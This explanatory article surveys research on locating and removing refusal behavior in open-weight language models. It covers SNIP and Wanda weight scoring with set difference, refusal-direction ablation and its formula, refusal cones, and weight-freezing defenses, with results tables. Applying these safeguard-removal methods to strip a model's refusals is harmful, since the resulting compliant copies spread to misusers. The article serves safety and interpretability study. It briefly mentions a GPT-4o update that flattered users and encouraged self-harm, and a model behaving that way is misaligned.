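# How Attribution Methods Can Locate and Disable Safety Behavior in Language Models

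## Refusal training, open weights and attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network contributes to a particular behavior, and researchers use them to explain and debug models. When that behavior is a language model's refusal of harmful requests, the scores also show what someone would have to delete to stop the refusals. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used such scores to choose which weights to remove from two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, and needed to remove only about 3% of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, call these techniques "inherently dual-use" because the insight that lets a researcher monitor or repair a model can help someone else get around its safeguards.

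Whether an outsider can act on the map depends on their access to the model. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and lets people use the model through an interface.

### How a transformer answers a request

One person might ask a chat assistant for five steps to bake bread, and another might ask for five key steps to commit a fraud, an example from Wei and colleagues. Most chat assistants are transformers, a type of neural network, and a transformer processes both requests with the same components.

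It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smaller Llama 2 model). These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that "steps" and "fraud" can bear on each other. The second part, which engineers call an MLP block, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list they received and leave the rest of it in place:

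stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces both the bread recipe and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" this way.

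The weights are the numbers, learned in training, by which the layers multiply whatever passes through them. They are the same for bread and for fraud. An activation is the value a component takes while the model processes a particular text, so activations differ between the two requests. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer that combines many weighted inputs into one output. (Wei and colleagues use the word for a single weight, so their counts of "neurons" are counts of weights.)

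Two more terms, direction and rank, describe patterns spread over many numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list of numbers in the stream, and the stream can lie more or less far along it. Researchers look for directions as well as neurons partly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. The best-known direction in this area is the refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ. A layer stores its weights in matrices, or rectangular tables, and any matrix equals a sum of simple pieces that each respond to one direction in the input and write one direction in the output. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of such pieces needed to produce it. Wei and colleagues call the pieces themselves "ranks" and remove some of them as an alternative to removing single weights.

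The two requests share much of their processing. According to Wei and colleagues, to refuse the second one, the model has to understand that the user wants a series of steps, recognize that fraud is illegal and harmful, and then compose a suitable refusal. Answering the bread request also uses the first ability and the general skill of writing a sentence. Anyone who wants to remove refusals and keep a working model has to find the parts used only for refusing.

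### How a base model learns to refuse

A base model has been pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. It does not refuse reliably, so developers teach it to by fine-tuning, a second and much smaller round of training. They may show the model example requests with good replies. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns to produce replies that human annotators rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as the principal method. To teach refusals in particular, developers can include pairs of harmless and harmful replies in this training, a step that *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes as ubiquitous among leading models. For the fraud request, the preferred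 reply is a refusal and the rejected one is a list of steps.

That procedure rewards a change in what the model writes without requiring the removal of its knowledge of how fraud works, and the easiest such change may leave that knowledge in place. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Several studies reviewed in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) go further and treat fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around abilities from pretraining. The experiments in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) support this view in controlled settings, where fine-tuning changed the pretrained abilities only minimally.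 The view does not always hold, since *Foundational Challenges* also cites cases in which fine-tuning gave a model new abilities.

More direct evidence is how easily refusals can be removed. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples undid a model's safety training. Ten examples are far too few to teach a broad subject, so a model that gives competent answers afterwards must largely have had the knowledge already. According to the same review, one reason is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Once a reply begins with "Sure" instead of "I am sorry", the model tends to go on to answer.

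Recognizing harm and refusing are also separable. Earlier work cited in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) suggests that a model that writes a harmful answer may still carry internal information that the request was harmful. So an edit could in principle break the link between recognition and refusal while leaving the recognition and the subject knowledge intact.

The training method may affect how concentrated that link is. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three models from different families and found that the method changes how a model computes refusal. None of the methods spread refusal over many components while also preserving general ability and keeping refusals correctable by small edits. A finding about one model's refusals therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to another model.

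### Attribution, ablation and the question of cause

The attribution methods relevant to removing refusals give each weight, neuron or other component an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to a chosen behavior. Other attribution methods trace an output to words in the input or documents in the training data. A typical method for scoring weights runs the model on a set of refusals and calculates how sharply its tendency to produce them would change if a given weight changed slightly. Multiplying that slope by the weight's value estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. The estimate takes little compute because it doesn't require deleting billions of weights one at a time, but it assumes that the slope stays constant as the weight goes to zero.

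In activation analysis, the researcher records activations while the model processes harmful and harmless requests, then looks for systematic differences between the two. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations alone whether a request was harmful.

Pruning sets chosen weights or neurons to zero. Engineers invented it to shrink models, which they do by deleting the lowest-scoring parts. To remove a behavior, one deletes parts that score high for it. Ablation is the more general term for removing a component or signal to see what the model does without it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, defines ablation as replacing an activation with zero or an average value, and contrasts it with patching, which substitutes the activation from a different input. For example, patching might copy a component's activation from the bread request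 into the run on the fraud request.

These interventions matter because the other evidence is only correlational. A component that is active whenever the model refuses may cause the refusal, but it could equally respond to text about crime or help write apologies. If removing the component stops the refusals and the model otherwise still works, the component plays some causal role in refusal.

Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads (parallel units within the attention parts) of the smaller Llama 2 model. On more than half of the heads, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But probe accuracy was a poor guide for choosing what to prune to remove refusals. When both methods left the model equally capable, pruning the heads with the most accurate probes raised compliance with harmful requests less than pruning weights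 chosen by attribution did.

A successful ablation also has limits. Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A set of components is necessary if removing it degrades the behavior, and sufficient if it alone reproduces the behavior while the rest of the model runs on activations from a contrasting input. They report that the sets researchers find typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behavior, and that redundant pathways often account for some of the rest. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, adds that researchers who run patching experiments assume the intervention does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, though they may not state this assumption.

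Removal requires a looser standard. It takes only a sufficient set, meaning any set of components whose change is enough to alter the behavior, even if changing other sets would also work. A developer who wants to protect the refusals has to worry about every such set, because someone who wants a compliant model needs only one.

### What weight access adds

A person who uses a model through a company's interface sends and receives text. They can reword a refused request, which sometimes works, but they cannot read the activations or set a weight to zero. The company can put filters around the model, and an output filter could block five steps for a fraud even if the model wrote them out. The company can also watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and replace or withdraw the model. Some arrangements fall between this and open weights. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that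 some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the interface, which lets them influence the weights without possessing them.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run attribution and ablation on their own hardware, unobserved. A developer may publish filters with an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially switch them off. The remaining safeguards are those in the weights themselves, which are the trained refusals and any gaps in the model's knowledge. Researchers are therefore interested in tamper resistance, or how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

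Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two releases from OpenAI. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies remain in circulation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists this inability to recall a model among the distinctive properties of open weights, along with the inability to monitor or moderate its use.

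The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and modify, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the risk of misuse to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. But they also note that one modified copy can spread to many people who could not have made it. Access to the weights also has large benefits, because it lets outsiders audit a model, check its developer's claims and do interpretability research that they could not do through an interface. Wei and colleagues chose Llama 2 partly because its weights were public.

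### Measuring refusal and ability

Researchers usually measure lost refusals by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as judged by a stated method. They use it for both cleverly worded prompts and edited models. If the model gets several tries at each request, the request commonly counts as a success when any of the replies answers it.

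The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend heavily on how the replies are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of prompt attack on three open-weight models. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by a keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% when a second language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were. A review of 50 replies from one of the models showed why the rates differed: 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help. The grading model also makes errors, which have not been measured, so the true rate may differ from 2.7%.

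The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety tries give about 60%. When Nguyen and colleagues put each request to a Llama 2 model 100 times without any attack, the success rate was 100% by the keyword check and 50% by the grading model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises two more problems: a judge may make more mistakes on one system than on another, and some supposedly harmful test requests are not harmful.

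An edit can damage a model so badly that it produces gibberish, which a keyword check counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. Results therefore also need a measure of utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues, who judged refusals by key phrases, measured utility as average accuracy on six standard tests. Removing the weights that scored highest for safety, without sparing those that ordinary tasks also needed, eliminated refusals in the smaller Llama 2 model but cut its accuracy from 0.58 to about 0.35. The edit had ruined the model's general ability too, since blind guessing would score roughly the same on these tests, three of which offer two options and three of which mostly offer four. Parameters are called safety-critical only if removing them weakens refusals much more than it weakens general ability.

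Utility scores are also limited because all six tests ask the model to choose among given answers. An edited model could keep its score but have become worse at writing a long, correct set of instructions. A high attack success rate and a good utility score together show that the model has stopped refusing and can still handle ordinary questions, but assessing the quality of its harmful answers requires a judge that reads their content.

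## Experiments that score weights

Wei and colleagues wanted to explain why refusals are so easy to undo. Earlier work had shown that a little fine-tuning, even on harmless data, could make a chat model comply with requests it used to refuse. One possible explanation is that refusals depend on a small number of weights that do little else, so a small change to the model can stop it from refusing. To test this, the team estimated how much each of several billion weights contributes to refusing and how much it contributes to everything else, using methods that engineers use to make models smaller.

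### Two scores borrowed from pruning

Both methods start from example conversations. Wei and colleagues built a safety dataset by giving harmful instructions to the smaller Llama 2 chat model and keeping its refusals. Their utility dataset paired ordinary instructions with good replies, with anything related to safety filtered out. A weight's safety score comes from the first dataset and its utility score from the second.

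Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, devised the first method to shrink image classifiers before training them. It relies on the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a reply a low probability:

L = −log(probability of the reply, given the request)

Training software can calculate the slope of the loss for every weight at once, meaning how fast L would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. If the slope stayed constant all the way down to zero, deleting a weight w would change the loss by −w × slope. The SNIP score is the size of that estimated change, averaged over the example conversations:

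SNIP score of w = average of |w × slope of L with respect to w|

Suppose a weight is 0.2 and the slope is −3 on a particular refusal. Deleting the weight should raise the loss by about 0.6, which would cut the probability of that refusal to roughly 55% of its original value. A weight of 2 with a slope of −0.1 is ten times larger, but deleting it should raise the loss by only 0.2.

The vertical bars in the formula discard the sign, so a high safety score shows that a weight matters to refusals but not whether deleting it would make them more or less likely.

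The second method, Wanda, comes from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023). It ignores the loss and estimates how much deleting a weight would change the output of the weight's own layer:

Wanda score of w = |w| × size of the input that w multiplies

Wanda gives a weight of 0.5 that multiplies an input of size 10 a score of 5, while a weight of 2 that multiplies an input of size 0.1 scores only 0.2. Wei and colleagues measured input sizes over the tokens of the reply, not the request, so the safety score reflects a weight's role in writing a refusal. Wanda is quick to compute because it needs no slopes. Its weakness is that a large change in one layer's output may make little difference to what the model writes. SNIP did slightly better in early trials, so the team used it for their main experiments.

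### Why the two behaviors need separating

Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores to remove refusals also removes much of what the model needs for ordinary replies. To see why, suppose a model has only four weights. Weight A helps form grammatical sentences, B and C help produce an apology when the model recognizes a harm, and D helps recall ordinary facts.

| Weight | Safety score | Utility score |
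|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 8 |

Weight A has the highest safety score because the model uses it to write sentences in general, including refusals. Deleting A and B, the two weights with the highest safety scores, removes 17 of the 25 points in the safety column, but also 10 of the 19 points in the utility column. The model would stop refusing, largely because it could no longer write properly.

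Now take the three highest safety scorers (A, B and C) and spare any that are also among the two highest utility scorers (A and D). That leaves B and C. Deleting them removes 15 safety points, almost as many as before, and only 2 utility points. Wei and colleagues used the same rule on the real models and called it set difference:

weights to remove = top safety scorers − top utility scorers

In real networks, unlike in the example, the effect of deleting a weight can depend on which others are missing, because some weights work together or can stand in for one another. Adding up scores doesn't account for this, so the researchers tried many combinations of cut-offs for the two lists and tested each pruned model directly.

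They applied the same idea to ranks, the simple pieces that add up to a weight matrix. For each layer, they recorded the output while the model processed refusals and found the few directions that accounted for most of it, then did the same for ordinary replies. Suppose a layer's output points mostly northeast during refusals and mostly north during ordinary replies. Deleting the whole northeast component would remove some of the northward output that ordinary replies depend on, so the method deletes only the eastward part. A real layer has thousands of dimensions instead of two, but the geometry is the same.

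Separating safety from utility mattered for ranks as well as weights. Wei and colleagues removed only the most important safety rank out of 4,096 from each matrix, without sparing what ordinary replies needed, and the smaller model's accuracy on the six utility tests fell from 0.58 to 0.38. Removing the top safety weights without separation had cut it to about 0.35.

### Results on the Llama 2 chat models

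The team tested each edited model in three ways on 100 harmful requests that they had kept out of the scoring. The first test used ordinary prompts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The other two left out the system prompt and added an attack. One attack added a string of characters optimized to defeat refusals, and the other made five random tries at each request and counted a success if any of them worked.

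The unedited models answered almost none of the requests under ordinary prompts. The table gives attack success rates for some of the edited ones.

| Model and what was removed | Ordinary prompts | Added string | Five tries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Smaller, 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Smaller, at most 6 of 4,096 ranks | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
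| Larger, 0.93% of weights | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Larger, 2.15% of weights | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Larger, at most 120 of 5,120 ranks | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The paper's main claim is that removing under 3% of weights, or about 2.5% of ranks, raises attack success from near zero to over 90% while accuracy stays above 50%. This holds for weights under ordinary prompts on both models, but for ranks it mostly holds only with one of the added attacks. Under ordinary prompts, the best rank edit on the smaller model raised attack success to 71%. One rank edit on the larger model raised it to 91%, but accuracy fell to 52%.

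Wei and colleagues describe the loss of utility as mild, but that understates it for the edits that removed the most refusals. Random guessing would average about 0.375 on the six tests, so when the smaller model's accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51, it lost about a third of its lead over guessing. The rank edit that reached 0.71 is in some ways more striking because it left accuracy unchanged, although it produced a less compliant model.

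In the rows for less than 1% of weights, refusals still mostly work but are much easier to defeat. This is clearest in the larger model, where the added strings never succeeded before the edit but succeeded 92% of the time after the researchers removed 0.93% of the weights. The missing system prompt may explain some of the gap between ordinary prompts and the other two tests, since the researchers didn't vary it separately.

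These edits also took little compute. A typical pruning experiment took about 12 minutes on one data-center GPU for the smaller model and half an hour for the larger one. Fine-tuning could already remove refusals at low cost, which was part of the team's case for publishing.

The 3% figure is the share of weights the edit removed, and those weights can be scattered through every layer. Wei and colleagues ranked each weight only against others in the same row of its matrix, so their selection drew on the whole network by design.

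The team also built a second version of the safety dataset that kept only the opening judgment of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", and dropped the explanation. Scores from this version were about as useful for choosing which weights to remove as scores from the full refusals. This fits other researchers' finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

### Probes, MLP blocks and the lowest scorers

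Wei and colleagues also tried using probe accuracy to choose which attention heads to prune, but this worked less well than set difference. The probes were accurate for almost every head. Even the least accurate one in the smaller model reached 78%. Information about harm is therefore available in many heads that may play no part in producing the refusal.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to probing, because a head contains many weights, and deleting all of them usually does more collateral damage than deleting individually selected weights. The result is as much evidence against deleting whole heads as it is against using probes to choose them.

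Wei and colleagues then asked where safety and utility were most entangled. For each matrix they compared the list of top safety scorers with the list of top utility scorers, using the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of weights on both lists ÷ number of weights on either list

In the four-weight example, A and B have the two highest safety scores, and A and D have the two highest utility scores. One weight is on both lists and three are on at least one, so the overlap is 1/3. In the smaller Llama 2 model, the overlap was lower in the MLP blocks than in the attention parts, and a similar comparison of ranks gave the same pattern. In the MLP blocks, fewer of the weights that matter most for refusing are also among those that matter most for ordinary replies, which should make refusals easier to remove there. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers might look for ways to make the two groups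 of weights harder to separate, and some later defenses against pruning take up this idea.

Finally, the researchers deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores from the smaller model. If high-scoring weights support refusals, some of the lowest-scoring ones might interfere with them. The deletion made the model slightly more resistant to both added attacks, and its accuracy stayed above 0.5. Deleting 10% of the weights at random was much more harmful, pushing accuracy below 0.5 and weakening refusals.

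The effect was small and didn't fully carry over to the larger model, where deleting the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made refusals less robust. The result for added strings is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had optimized those strings against unpruned models, and the strings may have stopped working simply because the model changed. Other researchers have since tried pruning to make models safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports fewer unsafe outputs from several models with weak or broken safety training, with little loss of usefulness.

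### Freezing the weights that matter for refusals

If removing certain weights destroys refusals, then protecting those weights might preserve refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this on the smaller model by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores, so that training could change only the others. They then fine-tuned the model on small sets of harmless instructions and replies. Attack success rates under ordinary prompts were as follows.

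| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| About 10% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| About 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| About 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights clearly reduced attack success when the model was trained on only 10 examples. With 100 examples, attack success was 0.89, compared with 0.94 when nothing was frozen, and that difference of five requests out of 100 could be chance. The smallest freeze, about 10% of the weights, had no visible effect, even though it covered over three times as many weights as the team had needed to delete to stop the refusals.

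The two experiments are compatible because an edit can stop refusals by breaking the process that produces them at one point, while a defense has to keep the whole process working. A frozen weight still multiplies its input by the same number, but training may have changed the earlier layers that supply the input and the later layers that use the result. The frozen weight can therefore stop affecting the answer. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old ones, although they did not trace any.

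Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, looked for such a detour in six newer models from four families. They first removed refusals by fine-tuning on harmful examples. They then fed activations from the original model into the damaged one, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusals came back. Next they froze every layer of the original model up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. All six models again refused almost nothing. The depth at which original activations restored refusals had moved above the frozen layers, so the damage was now in layers that training could still change.

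Still, a second language model, which judged whether replies were safe, rated the frozen models as less harmful than the unfrozen ones. Many more of the replies without a refusal phrase now included legal or ethical warnings. Freezing also worked well against small amounts of harmful data. On one Llama model, it worked with ten harmful examples but had failed by twenty-five. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose training data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but cannot stop someone who chooses how many to include.

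A stricter freeze has worked better in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored weights by a different method and let training change only the 10% that mattered least for safety. They trained three models on news classification, medical questions and school mathematics. Attack success rose by no more than 2 percentage points, compared with roughly 9 to 18 points when training could change a random 10%. The models learned the new tasks about equally well either way.

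Freezing weights failed to preserve refusals in Wei and colleagues' experiments, but *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) points to two other studies in which it succeeded. The studies differ in how many weights they froze, how they chose them and what they trained on. Qi and colleagues froze 90% of the weights and trained on narrow tasks, whereas Wei and colleagues froze at most 67% and trained on general instructions. General instructions may weaken refusals more, since they teach the model to comply with whatever it is asked.

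The disagreement matters less for open-weight models, because a freeze is a rule about how training runs and isn't part of the released file. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can enforce a freeze, as can a well-meaning developer who wants to adapt a downloaded model without weakening its refusals. But someone who wants to remove the refusals can train every weight, or delete some weights without any training.

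### Limits of the study and what later work adds

Wei and colleagues tested two models from Meta's Llama 2 family. They say that few other models with strong safety training had public weights at the time. Results from one family can't show how other training methods distribute refusal behavior across a model's weights. Llama 2 is also several generations old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

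Some of the basic pattern carries over to newer models. Qi and colleagues also tested SNIP scores on these models, by adding random noise to high-scoring weights instead of deleting them. In one Llama 3 model, adding noise to the 1% of weights with the highest SNIP scores raised attack success from 15.3% to 37.6%, while adding noise to a random 1% raised it only to 15.6%. The same test on a much larger Llama 3 model gave a similar result. In a Qwen model with a different architecture, attack success rose only from 3.2% to 9.8%. High-scoring weights matter for refusals in these models, but the size of the effect varies a lot.

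A second limit is that Wei and colleagues detected refusals by searching for key phrases, so a vague or incoherent reply could count as a successful attack. Lee and colleagues compared a phrase check with a safety classifier on about 91,000 replies to harmful requests, and the two gave different results for roughly one reply in ten. In 92% of those cases, the reply contained no refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe. The error rate for the pruned Llama 2 models could be higher or lower, but the phrase check probably overcounted successes there too, so some of the 92 successes out of 100 may have given no real help.

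Another weakness is that the test requests came from the same public list as the scoring requests, so they resembled the scoring data more closely than real misuse would. The researchers also tried many combinations of cut-offs and highlighted those that performed best, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is.

The six multiple-choice utility tests were also simple, and such tests can miss damage to other abilities. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), including two of the original researchers, measured utility with 17 tests that covered mathematics, programming and following instructions. Their pruned models lost the most on following instructions, which the original six tests barely measure.

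That study again used SNIP with set difference, but to find weights that support writing harmful answers once something has bypassed the refusals, rather than weights that support refusals. Unlike the original method, it kept the sign of the score, so that it removed only weights that made harmful answers more likely. A judge graded how specific and useful each answer was. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters sharply reduced harmful answers in three newer models, even when the researchers had also disabled refusals. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

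Orgad and colleagues also found that removing the weights for harmful answers left refusals in place, and that removing the weights for refusals left the model able to write harmful answers. These results are stronger evidence than the 2024 study could offer that refusing is largely separate from the ability to write harmful answers. They also explain why a model can still give competent harmful answers after its refusals are deleted.

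Both studies treat a low count of weights as a finding about the model, and Wei and colleagues also propose it as a measure of how brittle a model's refusals are. But the count depends on the method as well as the model. Their version of SNIP ignored the sign of each weight's effect, so the 3% probably included some weights whose removal did not help stop refusals or even made them more likely. A better method would find a smaller set in the same model, and papers from 2025 and 2026 report much smaller sets in various models. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that one neuron (a whole unit, not one weight) was enough in seven models. The original 3% is therefore an upper limit on how much of Llama 2 someone would have to remove to stop its refusals. Estimates of how much of the model takes part in refusing are a separate matter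 and vary with the dataset and scoring method.

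## Experiments on activations

Researchers can also run a different kind of test by altering the activations and leaving the weights unchanged. If the activations for refused requests differ consistently from those for answered requests, erasing that difference should stop the refusals. Adding it should make the model refuse requests it would normally answer.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a difference in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream while each model read a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the recordings within each set, and subtracted:

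refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Requests also differ in length, subject and wording, but averaging cancels out most of those differences. The calculation gives a different result at each layer, so the team tested these results and kept the one that worked best in each model.

A two-dimensional map can again illustrate the idea, with each request as a dot. A dot's east–west position depends on the request's subject, and its north–south position on whether the model is about to refuse. The fraud request lies at 4 east and 6 north, and the bread request at 1 east and 1 north. If harmful requests average 6 north, harmless ones average 1 north, and both groups have the same east–west average, then subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives an arrow 5 units long that points due north. This arrow is the refusal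 direction.

Removing the direction sets every dot's northward position to zero, so all the dots lie on the east–west line. The fraud request is now at 4 east and the bread request at 1 east. Later layers can still distinguish fraud from bread, but nothing marks fraud as something to refuse. Adding the direction moves a dot 5 units north, which puts the bread request at 6 north, among the requests that the model refuses.

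In a real model the refusal direction runs diagonally across thousands of dimensions, so removal uses a formula:

new activation = old activation − (old activation · r) × r

Here r is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and the product in brackets measures how far the activation lies along it. Arditi and colleagues applied the formula throughout the network so that no layer could restore the signal. They also showed that a one-time change to the weights has the same effect, so the finding also applies to the model files people download.

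Removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Removal alone would be weaker evidence, because an edit could stop refusals by damaging an ability they depend on, such as writing an apology. Since adding the direction also produces refusals, it must carry a signal that the rest of the model responds to.

Success rates varied widely between model families. With the direction removed, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to roughly 75% to 84% of the requests in a standard test, with or without their usual system prompt. The smallest Llama 2 chat model did so for about 80% of requests without its system prompt and about 23% with it. For the largest, the rates were about 63% and 4%. Llama 2's standard system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, which the edited models can apparently still follow, so refusal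 in Llama 2 does not depend only on this direction.

The edit had little effect on most tests of general ability, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. On the map, such a question might lie at 3 north, so removal moves it further than it moves the bread request.

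The method also works on newer models. Kazemi and colleagues applied it to seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, which then answered an average of 93% of harmful test requests, according to a judge that required a coherent reply without a refusal. Average accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on a general knowledge test and 0.5 points on school mathematics. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that, in a test covering 14 languages, a direction computed from English requests removed refusals in other languages almost perfectly.

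Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may be harder to control by steering along the refusal direction. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) examined one such model, a small Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, and found that the written reasoning disrupts simple steering.

Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect, and they note that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Finding one direction that works also does not rule out others.

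### Other directions and dormant features

An average difference is a crude way to find a direction because it includes anything that tends to accompany harmful requests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by their effects. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The search also penalized any change that removal caused in replies to harmless requests.

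Across seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, removing the optimized direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 points for the average-difference direction. Part of the side effect that Arditi and colleagues saw therefore came from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusals itself.

The same search found many working directions in each model, which Wollschläger and colleagues describe as cones. For example, if removing an arrow that points north suppresses refusals, and so does removing one that points straight up or any arrow between the two, then the arrows form a two-dimensional cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly.

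Two directions at a right angle can still belong to the same mechanism. Removing one from an activation leaves the other unchanged in that layer, but later layers compute new values from everything they receive, so the other may weaken there. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect and set a stricter condition: removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears in any layer. Several directions in each model met this condition. Each was less effective than the last, but their effects added up. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of them together suppressed refusals better than removing the average-difference direction.

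A search through thousands of dimensions might find directions that can disrupt refusals but that the model never uses. To check this, the team looked for text that would suppress one of the independent directions when added to a request. The text they found got harmful answers 36% of the time, so input can at least affect that direction. But the text was artificially optimized and very unlike what people normally type. The researchers also trained all their directions on the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

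In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, grouped by reason, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, incomplete questions, requests for abilities the model lacks, and questions that assume it has a body. The researchers computed a direction for each kind from average differences in activations. In the Gemma model, most pairs of directions were about 53 to 66 degrees apart, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

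The main effect of adding almost any of these directions was that the model refused more requests of every kind. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusal. One taken from questions that assume a body made the model stress that it isn't human, while one taken from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. But at the strengths for which the paper gives full results, the Gemma model refused at least 92% of requests in both the harmful and the harmless group, whichever direction the team added, which left little room for the directions to differ. Joad and colleagues saw a similar pattern at weaker settings, which makes their conclusion more convincing.

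Removal gave a more complicated result. For each model, the table shows the percentage of previously refused requests in a common test pool that the model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety refusals | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Most effective single kind | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

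Most directions computed from one kind of refusal did poorly on this pool, but a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds did well. In a separate test, removing the safety direction eliminated most refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or similar requests. The figures in the first row are surprisingly low compared with the success rates Arditi and colleagues reported for directions computed in much the same way. The greater variety of requests may explain part of the gap.

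Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what the kinds of refusal have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognizable concept. They found that a small set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger set was active in only one or a few.

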